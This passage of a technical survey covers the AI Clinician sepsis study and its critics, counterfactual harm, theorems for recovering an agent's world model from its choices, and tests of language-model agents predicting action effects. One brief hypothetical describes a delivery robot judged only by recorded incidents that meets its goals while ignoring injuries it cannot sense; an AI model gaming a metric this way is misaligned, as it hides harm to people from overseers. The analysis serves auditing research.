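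A policy that always picks the recommended treatment would give a weight of zero to any patient whose doctors chose differently even once. To avoid this, the researchers scored a softened policy that follows the recommendation 99 percent of the time and splits the remaining 1 percent among the other 24 treatments. Disagreement still reduces a patient's weight sharply. For example, if doctors give the recommended dose half of the time and a certain other dose a quarter of the time, each agreement roughly doubles the patient's weight, and each use of the other dose divides it by 600.

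The score therefore depends mainly on patients whose treatment matched the policy at nearly every step. If each decision had an independent 50% chance of matching, only about one record in 16,000 would match for 14 steps. Real decisions aren't independent, since a stable patient who needs no drugs will often receive none at every step. This makes complete matches more common, but many of them will come from patients who were never very ill.

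The researchers built 500 models from different random selections of the Boston data and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. The doctors' policy scored 56.9 and the AI Clinician's 84.5. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations had the lowest mortality. Imperial College London, the researchers' university, reported in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system matched or improved on the doctors' decision 98 percent of the time. That figure compares estimates, because no patient had been treated on the system's advice.

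The scores look wrong when roughly converted into death rates. Because of the discount, a patient who survives after 14.4 steps, the average length in the Boston data, contributes about 87 points instead of 100. On that scale, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17 percent, close to the 16.4 percent of these patients who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 2 percent. Better doses of two treatments seem very unlikely to prevent nine out of ten sepsis deaths. More likely, the higher score comes largely from patients who were going to survive anyway.

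### The critics and the reply

The most detailed criticism came from Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that the 2018 paper had also scored a policy of never giving either treatment, and that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They found it absurd that withholding treatment from septic patients would be better on average, and blamed the scoring method, which gives little weight to difficult cases where the program and the doctors disagree.

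Komorowski and colleagues agreed about the no-treatment policy. They considered it meaningless to compare its score with the others, because that score comes only from patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They denied that the same bias explained the AI Clinician's score. If it did, they argued, the program would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

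This reply is only partly convincing. Policy iteration produced the 500 policies from the transition counts, and importance sampling was then used to score them and pick one. A scoring method that favours healthy patients could therefore inflate the score of a policy that recommends plenty of drugs. But the order of these steps counts against the claim by Jeter and colleagues that the program learned to avoid treating very sick patients because of how it was scored, since the scoring could influence which policy was chosen but not how any of them was computed.

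Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the transition estimates fit the data. In response, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients, using the estimated transitions and the doctors' policy. The simulated patients had a death rate of 22.47 percent and an average stay of 14.51 steps, compared with 22.5 percent and 14.42 steps for the real patients.

The match is weak evidence for the model because simple counts almost guarantee it. Even a model that puts every living patient in a single state, and so cannot tell a dying patient from a recovering one, would reproduce the average stay and the death rate. It would need only two facts, that one step in 14.42 is a patient's last and that 22.5 percent of last steps end in death. To support the recommendations, the researchers would have to check the predictions for patients who received the recommended treatments instead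 of the usual ones, and those are the comparisons that confounding affects.

Mortality rose the further the actual doses were from the recommended ones, which the 2018 paper offered as support for the policy. Jeter and colleagues disputed this inference too, objecting that patients who received more fluid than the program advised may have been sicker to begin with. They added that the pattern differed between the two databases. In the Boston data, patients who received too little fluid by the program's standard had nearly twice the mortality, while in the other data a shortfall of up to 1.2 litres seemed to make no difference. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the evidence on restricting fluids is uncertain in medicine generally. They also acknowledged that the graph is flawed because it averages the gap over a patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre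 too little counts as a perfect match.

Some of the criticism was weaker. Jeter and colleagues tried to recreate the system, and showed a patient for whom their version recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. But their model differed from the original, because they used one-hour steps and trained it on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. As Komorowski and colleagues said, one patient's chart from a different model is no evidence about the original. They also had a good answer to the complaint that the program is rewarded only for final survival, not for restoring blood pressure. They pointed out that in several trials, treatments that improved short-term measurements had led to worse survival.

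The two sides largely agreed that the program was not ready for use. The reply describes it as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and acknowledges that it may have learned some incorrect decisions.

### Four-hour steps and later studies

One of the more productive criticisms concerned the four-hour time step. In that time, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that step may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, so the program may learn that vasopressors suit patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data.

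*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours and found that one and two hours worked best overall. But shorter steps may not be enough. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found, in a trial with simulated patients, that policies trained on any fixed schedule adapt poorly when the time between decisions varies, as it does on a real ward. The usual retrospective evaluation could not detect this weakness because the test records used the same fixed steps as the training records.

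Evaluation has improved more slowly than the models. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations in earlier medical work to the lack of a standard procedure, and propose one. The association between following a program's advice and surviving is still used as evidence. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that patients died less often when their care matched the recommendations of a newer model, which was trained on more than 3,500 patients and tested on nearly 11,000 others. The objection about sicker patients applies to that finding too.

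Only a prospective trial, in which some patients' treatment depends on the program, could settle whether its advice saves lives. The AI Clinician has taken some steps towards one. According to a trial registration that Syfrah reproduces, the researchers first showed its recommendations to off-duty doctors, using batches of patient data without names. They then planned to run it in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 participants for this second study, including both doctors and patients, and the doctors evaluate the system. The study can reveal recommendations that doctors consider dangerous, but it is far too small to measure an effect on deaths.

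The same caution applies to more elaborate patient simulators. The review *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a learned simulator can amplify bias if it is wrong, and recommends prospective validation for any policy derived from one.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Even if a perfect trial removed all the errors described so far and gave the hospital the true probability of each outcome under each treatment, the hospital might still not know whether a treatment harms people. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both have a survival rate of 80 percent, so an agent that compares expected survival has no reason to prefer either.

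The difference lies in what would have happened to the same patients without treatment:

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Survive, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

The last row shows the harm. The figures for treatment 2 assume it is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who would not. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

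Their definition makes this comparison general. It requires a default action, here no treatment, and a measure U of how good each outcome is for the patient. If action a led to outcome y, the harm it did is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* under the default, given a and y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y)), summed over the possible outcomes y\*

The formula measures harm by how much better each outcome the patient might have had under the default would have been than the actual one. Outcomes that would have been worse add nothing to harm, and a matching formula counts them as benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected welfare over the default. This gain is 0.3 for both treatment 1 (0.3 − 0) and treatment 2 (0.4 − 0.1), so an agent that maximises expected welfare treats them as equivalent. A harm-averse agent subtracts λ times the harm from the welfare, and chooses treatment 1 for any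 λ above zero.

Transition probabilities do not determine how many patients a treatment harms, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. If 50 percent of patients survive without treatment and 80 percent survive with it, the treatment could harm anywhere from 0 to 20 patients in 100. To narrow that range, the agent needs a structural causal model, which can replay a case with the same chance factors but a different action.

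Penalising deaths more heavily after treatment 2 is not a generally reliable way to avoid this. Richens and colleagues proved that for any objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, there is some change in how the outcomes arise after which a policy that is best by the objective does needless harm, even if the agent retrains. The proof assumes that the patient's welfare depends to some degree on outcomes and that there are at least two alternatives to the default. It does not show that such changes are common.

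A more realistic test used a model of how the drug aripiprazole reduces the severity of symptoms, fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small gains in the average effect came with large increases in harm, so a lower dose could reduce the expected harm by 90 percent and the average effect by only 2 percent. The estimate of harm depends on the model's assumptions about how each patient would have done without the drug, which the trials could not measure directly.

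The definition also depends heavily on the default, and changing the default can reverse which treatment counts as harmful. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when asking whether a medicine harms, and standard care when asking whether a doctor was negligent. Suppose treatment 2 is the standard care, and its fatal reactions are unrelated to how patients respond to treatment 1. A patient given treatment 1 then has a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance of dying when treatment 2 would have saved her. Treatment 1 therefore does harm, while treatment 2 does none because it is the default.

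Critics have proposed a different causal definition of harm. In simple cases, an action is harmful under this definition if it leaves someone below a default level of welfare and any other available action would have been better for them. Richens and colleagues object that the definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful, and that it is too hard to compute for problems like choosing a dose.

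A more basic objection is that harm aversion can lead to more deaths. Suppose a third treatment cures 88 percent of patients and kills 12 percent. With no treatment as the default, it harms 6 patients in 100, so if survival counts as 1, it is worth 0.88 − 0.06λ. Treatment 1 is worth 0.80. An agent with λ above about 1.33 will choose treatment 1, and 8 more patients in every 100 will die. A patient who only wants to survive, and doesn't know which group she belongs to, would choose the third treatment. To justify treatment 1, one has to hold that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, and better transition estimates can't establish that.

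## Reading an agent's transition probabilities from its behaviour

Anyone with access to the AI Clinician's files can look up its transition estimates in a table. An agent that learned by trial and error often has only a policy, such as a large neural network in which no number is labelled as a transition probability. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents like this don't need a model of the world, because the world is its own best model.

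Richens and colleagues' theorem contradicts him for agents that are competent enough at multi-step goals, because an observer can recover a world model from their policies. In this theorem, "world model" means only a set of approximate transition probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term has several meanings, and some researchers use it for video generators and simulators.

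### Goal depth and failure rate

The agent in the theorem receives a goal and chooses its actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal puts several of these in order, and its depth is the number of parts. "Collect the parcel, then take it to the ward, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3. A goal can also include alternatives, and the agent only has to achieve one of them.

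The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8 and the agent achieves it with probability 0.6, the failure rate on that goal is 0.25. If even the best policy rarely achieves a goal, the agent's low success rate on it doesn't by itself raise δ.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
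- Some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other state.
- The agent observes the state fully and doesn't choose at random.
- Its failure rate is at most δ, which is below 1, on every goal up to depth n.

It assumes nothing about how the engineers trained the agent or what is inside it. Let p be the true probability T(s, a, s′) of some transition, and p̂ the figure that the observer recovers. Then

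|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound shrinks as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals, and enough depth can offset a high failure rate. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could on goals of depth 2,001, the bound for a transition with probability 0.5 is still 0.05.

### The point where the choice switches

Suppose the delivery robot is delayed on 30 percent of its trips through the corridor, and an observer wants to recover that figure from its policy. The observer gives it a goal with two alternatives:

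- turn left first, then make ten trips through the corridor with at most k delays, or
- turn right first, then make ten trips with more than k delays.

The robot can't influence how many delays occur, since each trip is an independent draw with the same probability. Its only useful decision is which alternative to attempt, and its first turn reveals that decision. The observer asks for this first action with k = 0, then k = 1, and so on:

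| k | Chance of at most k delays | Chance of more than k delays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 4 |

A robot that never fails will switch at k = 3, and dividing 3 by the 10 trips gives an estimate of 0.3. The exact match is luck, because any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36 would produce a switch at k = 3. More trips would narrow the range.

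The observer needs to see only the robot's first action for each goal, not the ten trips. These actions are informative because the observer assumes the robot usually chooses well.

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose an alternative that is half as likely to succeed as the other. It could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

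The proof of the bound follows the same reasoning. Let m be the number of tries. A goal with m tries has a depth of 2m + 1, because each try adds one step for taking the action and one for getting the result, and the first turn adds one more. At the switching point k\*, the chance of k\* or more changes must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and so must the chance of k\* or fewer. Otherwise the agent would have failed too often on one side of the switch. By a standard inequality, the chance that a count lies t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same limit holds below the mean. So k\* is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean, mp. The standard deviation is √(mp(1 − p)), and dividing the distance between k\* and mp by m gives the theorem's bound.

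### Agents with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers used a simplified procedure that compares runs of consecutive successes with runs of consecutive failures. These are some of the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

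| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents violated the theorem's main assumption. No matter how much experience they had, their failure rate on some goals was 1, and at that rate the theorem guarantees nothing. The recovery still worked because the agents' average failure rate was low. The average error also shrank with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case.

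This is weaker evidence about trial-and-error learners than it may seem, because each agent built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model from the agents' choices alone, but not whether it works as well on a neural network that never stored one.

Most of the error that remains at great depth seems to come from the agents' own estimates. With 10,000 steps spread evenly over 100 state-action pairs, an agent sees each pair about 100 times. If five outcomes are equally likely, estimates from 100 observations are off by 0.032 on average by chance alone, almost exactly the 0.031 in the table. The same rough calculation for 2,000 steps gives 0.07.

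The procedure can therefore reveal an agent's mistakes. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent is nearly optimal by its own model, even an inaccurate one, the procedure returns the probabilities in that model. Suppose the delivery robot acts on its estimate of 0.005 for the risk of injury. With 200 trips per goal, it would switch at k = 1, and the observer would recover 1/200, or 0.005. A robot that acted on the true risk of 0.02 would switch at k = 4, so an auditor could discover the fourfold error without inspecting the robot's software.

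The method needs many more questions in larger environments. The experiment's small environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 tries per goal, an observer who halves the range of k each time needs about six questions for each combination, or 12,000 in all. An environment with a million states and ten actions has ten trillion combinations.

### Rare disasters

The bound is least informative about unlikely events. With goals of depth 101, which allow 50 tries, and an agent that never fails, it gives:

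| True probability | Permitted error | Error as a multiple of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.42 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 4.5 |

The permitted error falls as the event becomes rarer, but more slowly than its probability does. To guarantee an estimate within 50 percent of the true value when p is 0.001, the agent would need to be perfect on goals of depth 8,000.

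If a disaster has a probability of 0.001 per trip, the chance of none in 50 trips is about 0.95, so a perfect agent chooses "at most k" for every k, starting at zero. An agent that believes the disaster is impossible makes the same choices, as does one that puts the risk at 0.013 per trip. In the version of the procedure used to prove the bound, the observer records a probability of zero for all three. The disaster would begin to affect a perfect agent's choices only at 693 trips, when at least one occurrence becomes more likely than none.

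An error of 0.001 in an estimated probability can change a moral verdict. If each trip carries a 0.001 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 trips is 63 percent. A robot that estimates this risk as zero would satisfy any limit on its predicted risk.

Richens and colleagues accept that an agent that sometimes fails or handles only goals of limited depth may not need to learn every unlikely transition. This limit comes partly from the procedure, because other goals could require finer knowledge. An agent that had to choose between causing the disaster in one try and getting ten heads in a row from a fair coin (a probability of 1/1,024) would need a very accurate estimate of the disaster's probability. The theorem's perfect agent handles such goals too, but a delivery robot's training is unlikely to include them, and a good delivery record is no evidence that the robot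 would choose correctly.

Harmful transitions pose a further difficulty. To estimate the risk of injury, the observer has to give the robot goals such as "make 50 trips and injure more than two people". The theorem applies to agents that pursue whatever goal they receive, but a robot trained to avoid injuring people might choose "at most k" every time. The procedure would then return zero whatever the robot had learned about the risk, and the observer could mistake the robot's good values for ignorance.

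The theorem does not cover irreversible harm, though it can cover delays and injuries that heal. Its proof relies on the agent being able to return to the starting state and try again, so it assumes that every state can be reached from every other. A model that represents death realistically violates this assumption, because no action leads from a state in which someone has died back to one in which that person is alive.

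### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound also gives no useful information about agents that are competent only at goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues also proved that such an agent's policy may be consistent with any transition probabilities, so this isn't a weakness of the method.

To do well on such goals, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired next state. If the robot's goal is to be at its destination at the next step with nobody injured, the slow route is the best choice whether the corridor's risk is 0.005 or 0.5. The proof uses an even simpler case, where every action has the same effects, so any policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are.

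Longer goals are different because they involve repeated actions, so the probability of an outcome determines how many times to expect it. Whether three delays in ten trips are too many to expect depends on how likely a delay is on each trip, not just on which route is riskier.

In an ethical evaluation, an agent that knows only which action is best can choose the one with the lowest immediate risk of injury, but it can't tell whether that risk is below a limit of 0.01. The theorem implies that success at immediate goals is no evidence that an agent has learned the transition probabilities, though the agent may still have learned them.

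### Agents that choose at random or see only part of the state

Many trained agents choose actions partly at random, and few observe everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For a randomised agent, the observer looks at how likely it is to choose each alternative, and treats the more likely one as its choice. The failure rate now has to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin every time would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound for m tries is also looser:

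|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

After 50 tries with no failures, the bound for a disaster with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.035, or 35 times the actual probability. Cifuentes finds this loss of precision reasonable, since an agent that doesn't know which strategy is best can partly compensate by mixing several.

The result for partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that the agent never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the right state and try the right action often enough, without noticing. It needs to know the true probability only for its first decision, which is between "at most k" and "more than k".

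This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. Cifuentes notes that an agent may not need the true probabilities if its goals refer only to what it observes, and that a penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result. The first exception matters for ethics. If the delivery robot has no sensor for injuries and its owner judges it by the incidents it records, it can meet its goals perfectly while its policy contains no information about how often it hurts people.

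Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals that the agent must master. Comparing two runs is enough, such as one change in a single try against 50 tries in a row without a change. The error shrinks faster as goals get deeper, but small probabilities are still a problem. If the probability of a change in one try, p, is below about 0.056, a perfect agent in this example chooses the run without changes, and the method records zero.

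Another extension limits the agent's average failure rate instead of its failure rate on every goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that if an agent's average failure rate is low on "at most k" and "more than k" goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities is low too. This assumption is more realistic and fits the experiment with 20 states. But a low average error doesn't rule out a large error on one dangerous transition. Among 2,000 transitions, a completely wrong probability for one adds at most 0.0005 to the average error. Nayebi also remarks that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

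For agents that see only part of the state, Nayebi uses bets on whether some event will follow a fixed sequence of actions. The agent's prediction doesn't affect what happens. A yes-or-no bet shows only whether the agent treats the event as more or less likely than not, so agents with different probabilities can make identical bets. To distinguish them, an observer can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance to find the probability at which the agent switches.

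This approach seems better suited to rare harms. With 50 evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that never fails, the typical error is at most 0.01, which is still too coarse for a risk of 0.001. But to enforce a risk limit of 0.01, an examiner could offer the agent a single choice between betting on an injury during the next trip and entering a lottery that wins one time in a hundred. The agent doesn't have to try to injure anyone. Its choice is informative only if it cares about winning.

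Nayebi proved that even exact transition probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened to the same person under a different action, so neither extension covers counterfactual harm.

### Certifying one transition at a time

A delivery robot may know its usual corridor well and the basement hardly at all. *World Models in Pieces* therefore certifies individual transitions instead of using a single failure rate for all goals. It proves that if an agent isn't optimal and its choices depend only on the goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 1, some sufficiently deep goal will make the agent fail more often than that.

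For each transition, the examiner asks the agent to choose between exactly r changes in m tries and exactly r + 1. A perfect agent prefers the larger number when p is above (r + 1)/(m + 1), so its choices divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals. For a certified transition, with a failure rate below one half,

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

With 100 tries, a failure rate of 0.01 and a true probability of 0.5, the new bound is 0.008, compared with 0.05 for the original theorem. For rare events, the original bound is tighter. With 50 tries and no failures, it is 0.0045 for a true probability of 0.001, while the new bound is about 0.01 whatever the probability.

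The certification algorithm needs the true probability, p, as an input. It uses the agent's choices to calculate an interval that must contain p if those choices are good enough, then checks whether the true p is in it. The paper defends this requirement by saying that a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements can often supply a reliable figure. The algorithm is meant to find out where an agent's behaviour matches the world, and it doesn't use the true probability to calculate the estimate p̂. That defence is fair for testing a robot in a laboratory that has already measured the risks, but it doesn't help with a rare disaster whose probability nobody knows.

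Even with the true figure, the result depends on the test's settings. Suppose the delivery robot acts on an injury risk of 0.005 per trip when the true risk is 0.02. With a permitted failure rate of 0.1, it passes a test with 50 trips per goal but fails one with 100. In 50 trips, no injuries and exactly one injury are almost equally likely (0.364 and 0.372), so the robot loses very little by choosing the wrong one. The estimate recovered from the 50-trip test is 0.0098, about half the true risk.

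The paper's main test of accuracy used agents trained on 4,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a failure rate of 0.01 and a goal depth setting of 100, only 7.3 percent of the tested transitions received a certificate, but the estimates for those transitions were off by about 0.003 on average. At a failure rate of 0.15, 40.2 percent received one. All the tested transitions had true probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so the test provides no evidence about rare events.

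In a second experiment, the researchers put a key and a door in certified parts of a 625-cell maze, and a pen and paper in uncertified parts. The agent reliably found the key and reached the door, but it repeatedly walked into walls and got stuck on the way to the pen and paper. This single demonstration illustrates how a certificate could be used to keep an agent in places where its model is accurate.

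Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They prove that agents that follow goals expressed in language must have partial world models, which cover the states and actions relevant to those goals. In tabletop robotics tasks, planning with partial models earned higher rewards than planning with full ones.

*World Models in Pieces* also identifies a risk in inferring an agent's model without outside measurements. If an agent performs badly on some set of goals, an observer can construct a false model in which the same behaviour counts as competent. So if an investigator assumes after an accident that the robot acted sensibly on its beliefs, they may attribute to it beliefs it never had. The robot may have had an accurate model but planned badly.

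### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not use or know the model that an observer can recover from its behaviour. As an extreme example, suppose someone who understood the environment compiled a huge table of the best first action for every goal. A machine that only looked up its actions in this table would satisfy the theorem's conditions. An observer could recover accurate transition probabilities from its choices, even though the machine never calculates or consults a probability. It is transition-aware only in the sense that its behaviour implies those probabilities.

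The gap matters when an agent has to apply a moral rule to its predictions. To apply a limit on the risk of injury, the agent needs a number to compare with the limit. If that number exists only as a pattern across thousands of possible choices, the agent can't make the comparison unless someone extracts it. Engineers could extract the number and build the check themselves. Richens and colleagues see extraction as a promising use of their result, because it offers a way to obtain a model of an environment from an agent that understands that environment better than its supervisors do.

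The method can also miss knowledge that the agent has. An agent with an accurate model may fail at deep goals because it plans badly, and its choices will then reveal little about what it knows. Researchers who can examine the agent's internal activity may still find the model.

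## Language-model agents asked to predict the effects of their actions

A language model can serve as a world model by reading a description of the situation and a proposed action, then writing a description of what would happen next. It doesn't need a table of states and probabilities. In the household text game ALFWorld, the action might be "go to sidetable 1", and a correct prediction would list the objects on that table. The text rarely describes the full state, so the model usually works from the whole history of actions and responses. Unlike in the merging car example, engineers don't have to list the possible outcomes in advance, so the model can in principle predict an effect that nobody thought of.

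Researchers can compare the predicted state with the real one, check the model's calibration if it also gives probabilities, and test whether an agent acts on its own predictions. A good result on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. A model could predict most outcomes correctly but assign 100% probability to every prediction, or it could act against its own correct report, as in the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues.

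### Hidden changes in a business database

ServiceNow is a platform companies use to manage staff accounts, equipment and technical faults. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test on a ServiceNow database with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, programs that run automatically when certain data change. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. The first assignment brings his total above three items, so a workflow lowers his security clearance. This triggers a second workflow, which removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance than he now has. The agent sees only messages confirming that its commands succeeded.

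To test prediction, the researchers gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sequences of one to five commands. The models had to list every resulting change in the database, with the table, the column, the old value and the new value. The prompt described the tables and tools and gave some examples, but it didn't include the workflows' rules. The score for each command was

overlap = (changes both predicted and real) / (changes predicted, real or both)

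This is a strict measure. If a command causes 12 changes and a model predicts 12, of which 4 are right, the model has found a third of the changes, but the overlap is 20 percent because the two lists contain 20 distinct changes. GPT-5.1 averaged 18 percent and the other two models 22 percent. The models got the complete list right in 5 to 9 percent of cases. They scored below 30 percent on the reverse task of working out the exact command from the changes.

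The overlap counts every logged change, including obvious ones such as the field the command was meant to edit, so it doesn't measure hidden effects separately. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed far too few changes, and Gupta and colleagues found that the models missed important side effects. For instance, creating a fault report also updates a table of performance measurements.

They conclude that the models have no transition model and only produce plausible guesses, but the test doesn't quite establish that. A human administrator who had never seen the workflows would also fail to predict them. Some errors were about format, such as writing "0" for "False", and no model got the first command in a sequence completely right, possibly because the prompt gave no starting state. The safer conclusion is that models can't work out one company's rules from general knowledge of such software.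 The employee loses his equipment whether the agent was incapable of predicting the loss or just lacked the information.

### Text games and a simulated shop

The same generation of models did much better in simpler settings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, asked models to predict the next message in several text environments. ALFWorld involves household chores, SciWorld simple science experiments, TextWorld adventure games, and WebShop a simulated online shop. A prediction counted only if it matched the real message exactly, including whether the task was now complete. These are some of the results, in percent:

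| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 |

Giving GPT-5 three examples nearly quadrupled its score in SciWorld. Three examples can't teach many of the game's rules, so GPT-5 probably knew most of the rules already and had been losing marks for its wording.

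The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, on 40,000 recorded episodes for each of the three games and 70,000 for the shop, all produced by GPT-4o. In ALFWorld and SciWorld they also gave every predictor a full description of the starting state, including things a player can't see, such as the contents of closed drawers.

An agent that plans several steps ahead needs a series of correct predictions. At 79.1 percent accuracy per step, the chance of ten correct predictions in a row is about 10 percent if the errors are independent. Yet when agents planned purchases in the trained predictor and researchers replayed the actions in the real WebShop, the plans succeeded about two-thirds as often as when the agents worked in the shop directly. Many errors evidently didn't affect whether the purchase succeeded. In ALFWorld, the replayed plans did almost as well as direct play.

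The predictor was less reliable for agents that behaved unlike the one in its training data. In one SciWorld experiment, Li and colleagues trained it only on GPT-4o's episodes. The weaker GPT-4o-mini succeeded with 6 percent of its replayed plans, compared with 13 percent when it played the game directly. Training the predictor on episodes from four agents raised the success rate of the replayed plans to 10 percent. These numbers are small, but they suggest a problem for predicting harm. Competent agents rarely take disastrous actions, so records of their behaviour contain few examples of the consequences.

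### Why the scores differ so much

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), the Qwen team trained models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including search engines, computer terminals and Android phones. To test the models, the team collected 2,170 real responses from such environments and had GPT-5.2 score each prediction against the real response for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The team's larger model averaged 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3. These are average quality scores, not percentages of correct predictions.

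For the second result, the team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict the next output of an environment, then had it carry out tasks in a terminal. In some turns, the model's written reasoning contained an explicit prediction of what its command would do. Before the training, 69.9 percent of those predictions agreed in meaning with the real output, and afterwards 78.3 percent did.

| Test | What the model predicts | Scoring | Result |
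|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Every logged change in a database | Overlap with the real changes | 18 to 22 percent |
| Li and colleagues, ALFWorld | The game's next message | Exact match | 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without examples, over 99 percent for trained models |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, collected responses | The next output of a program, website or device | Marks out of 100 from another model | 58.7 for the best model |
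| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, terminal tasks | Whatever the agent chose to predict | Agreement in meaning | 69.9 percent, then 78.3 after training |

Some of the difference comes from how many changes a model has to predict correctly. One database operation in *World of Workflows* produced 88 logged changes. If a model had an independent 95 percent chance of predicting each one correctly, it would get the whole list right about 1 percent of the time.

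Prediction accuracy also depends on the information available to the predictor. ALFWorld follows fixed rules and the predictor knew the full starting state, whereas the database's rules were hidden. Search results were the hardest category in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, with a best score of 37.8. They depend on web pages that the model can't see and that keep changing.

The terminal figures also leave out every turn in which the agent made no explicit prediction. An agent may be more likely to write down a prediction when the outcome is easy to foresee. The trained and untrained models may have made predictions on different turns, so part of the rise from 69.9 to 78.3 percent could reflect easier predictions.

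Newer, more capable models would probably score higher than those in the database test. But gains in general ability don't always improve simulation. In the Qwen team's comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 56.6, slightly below the older Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.8, mainly because it was much worse at predicting how software tools would respond.

### Training a model to predict the next state

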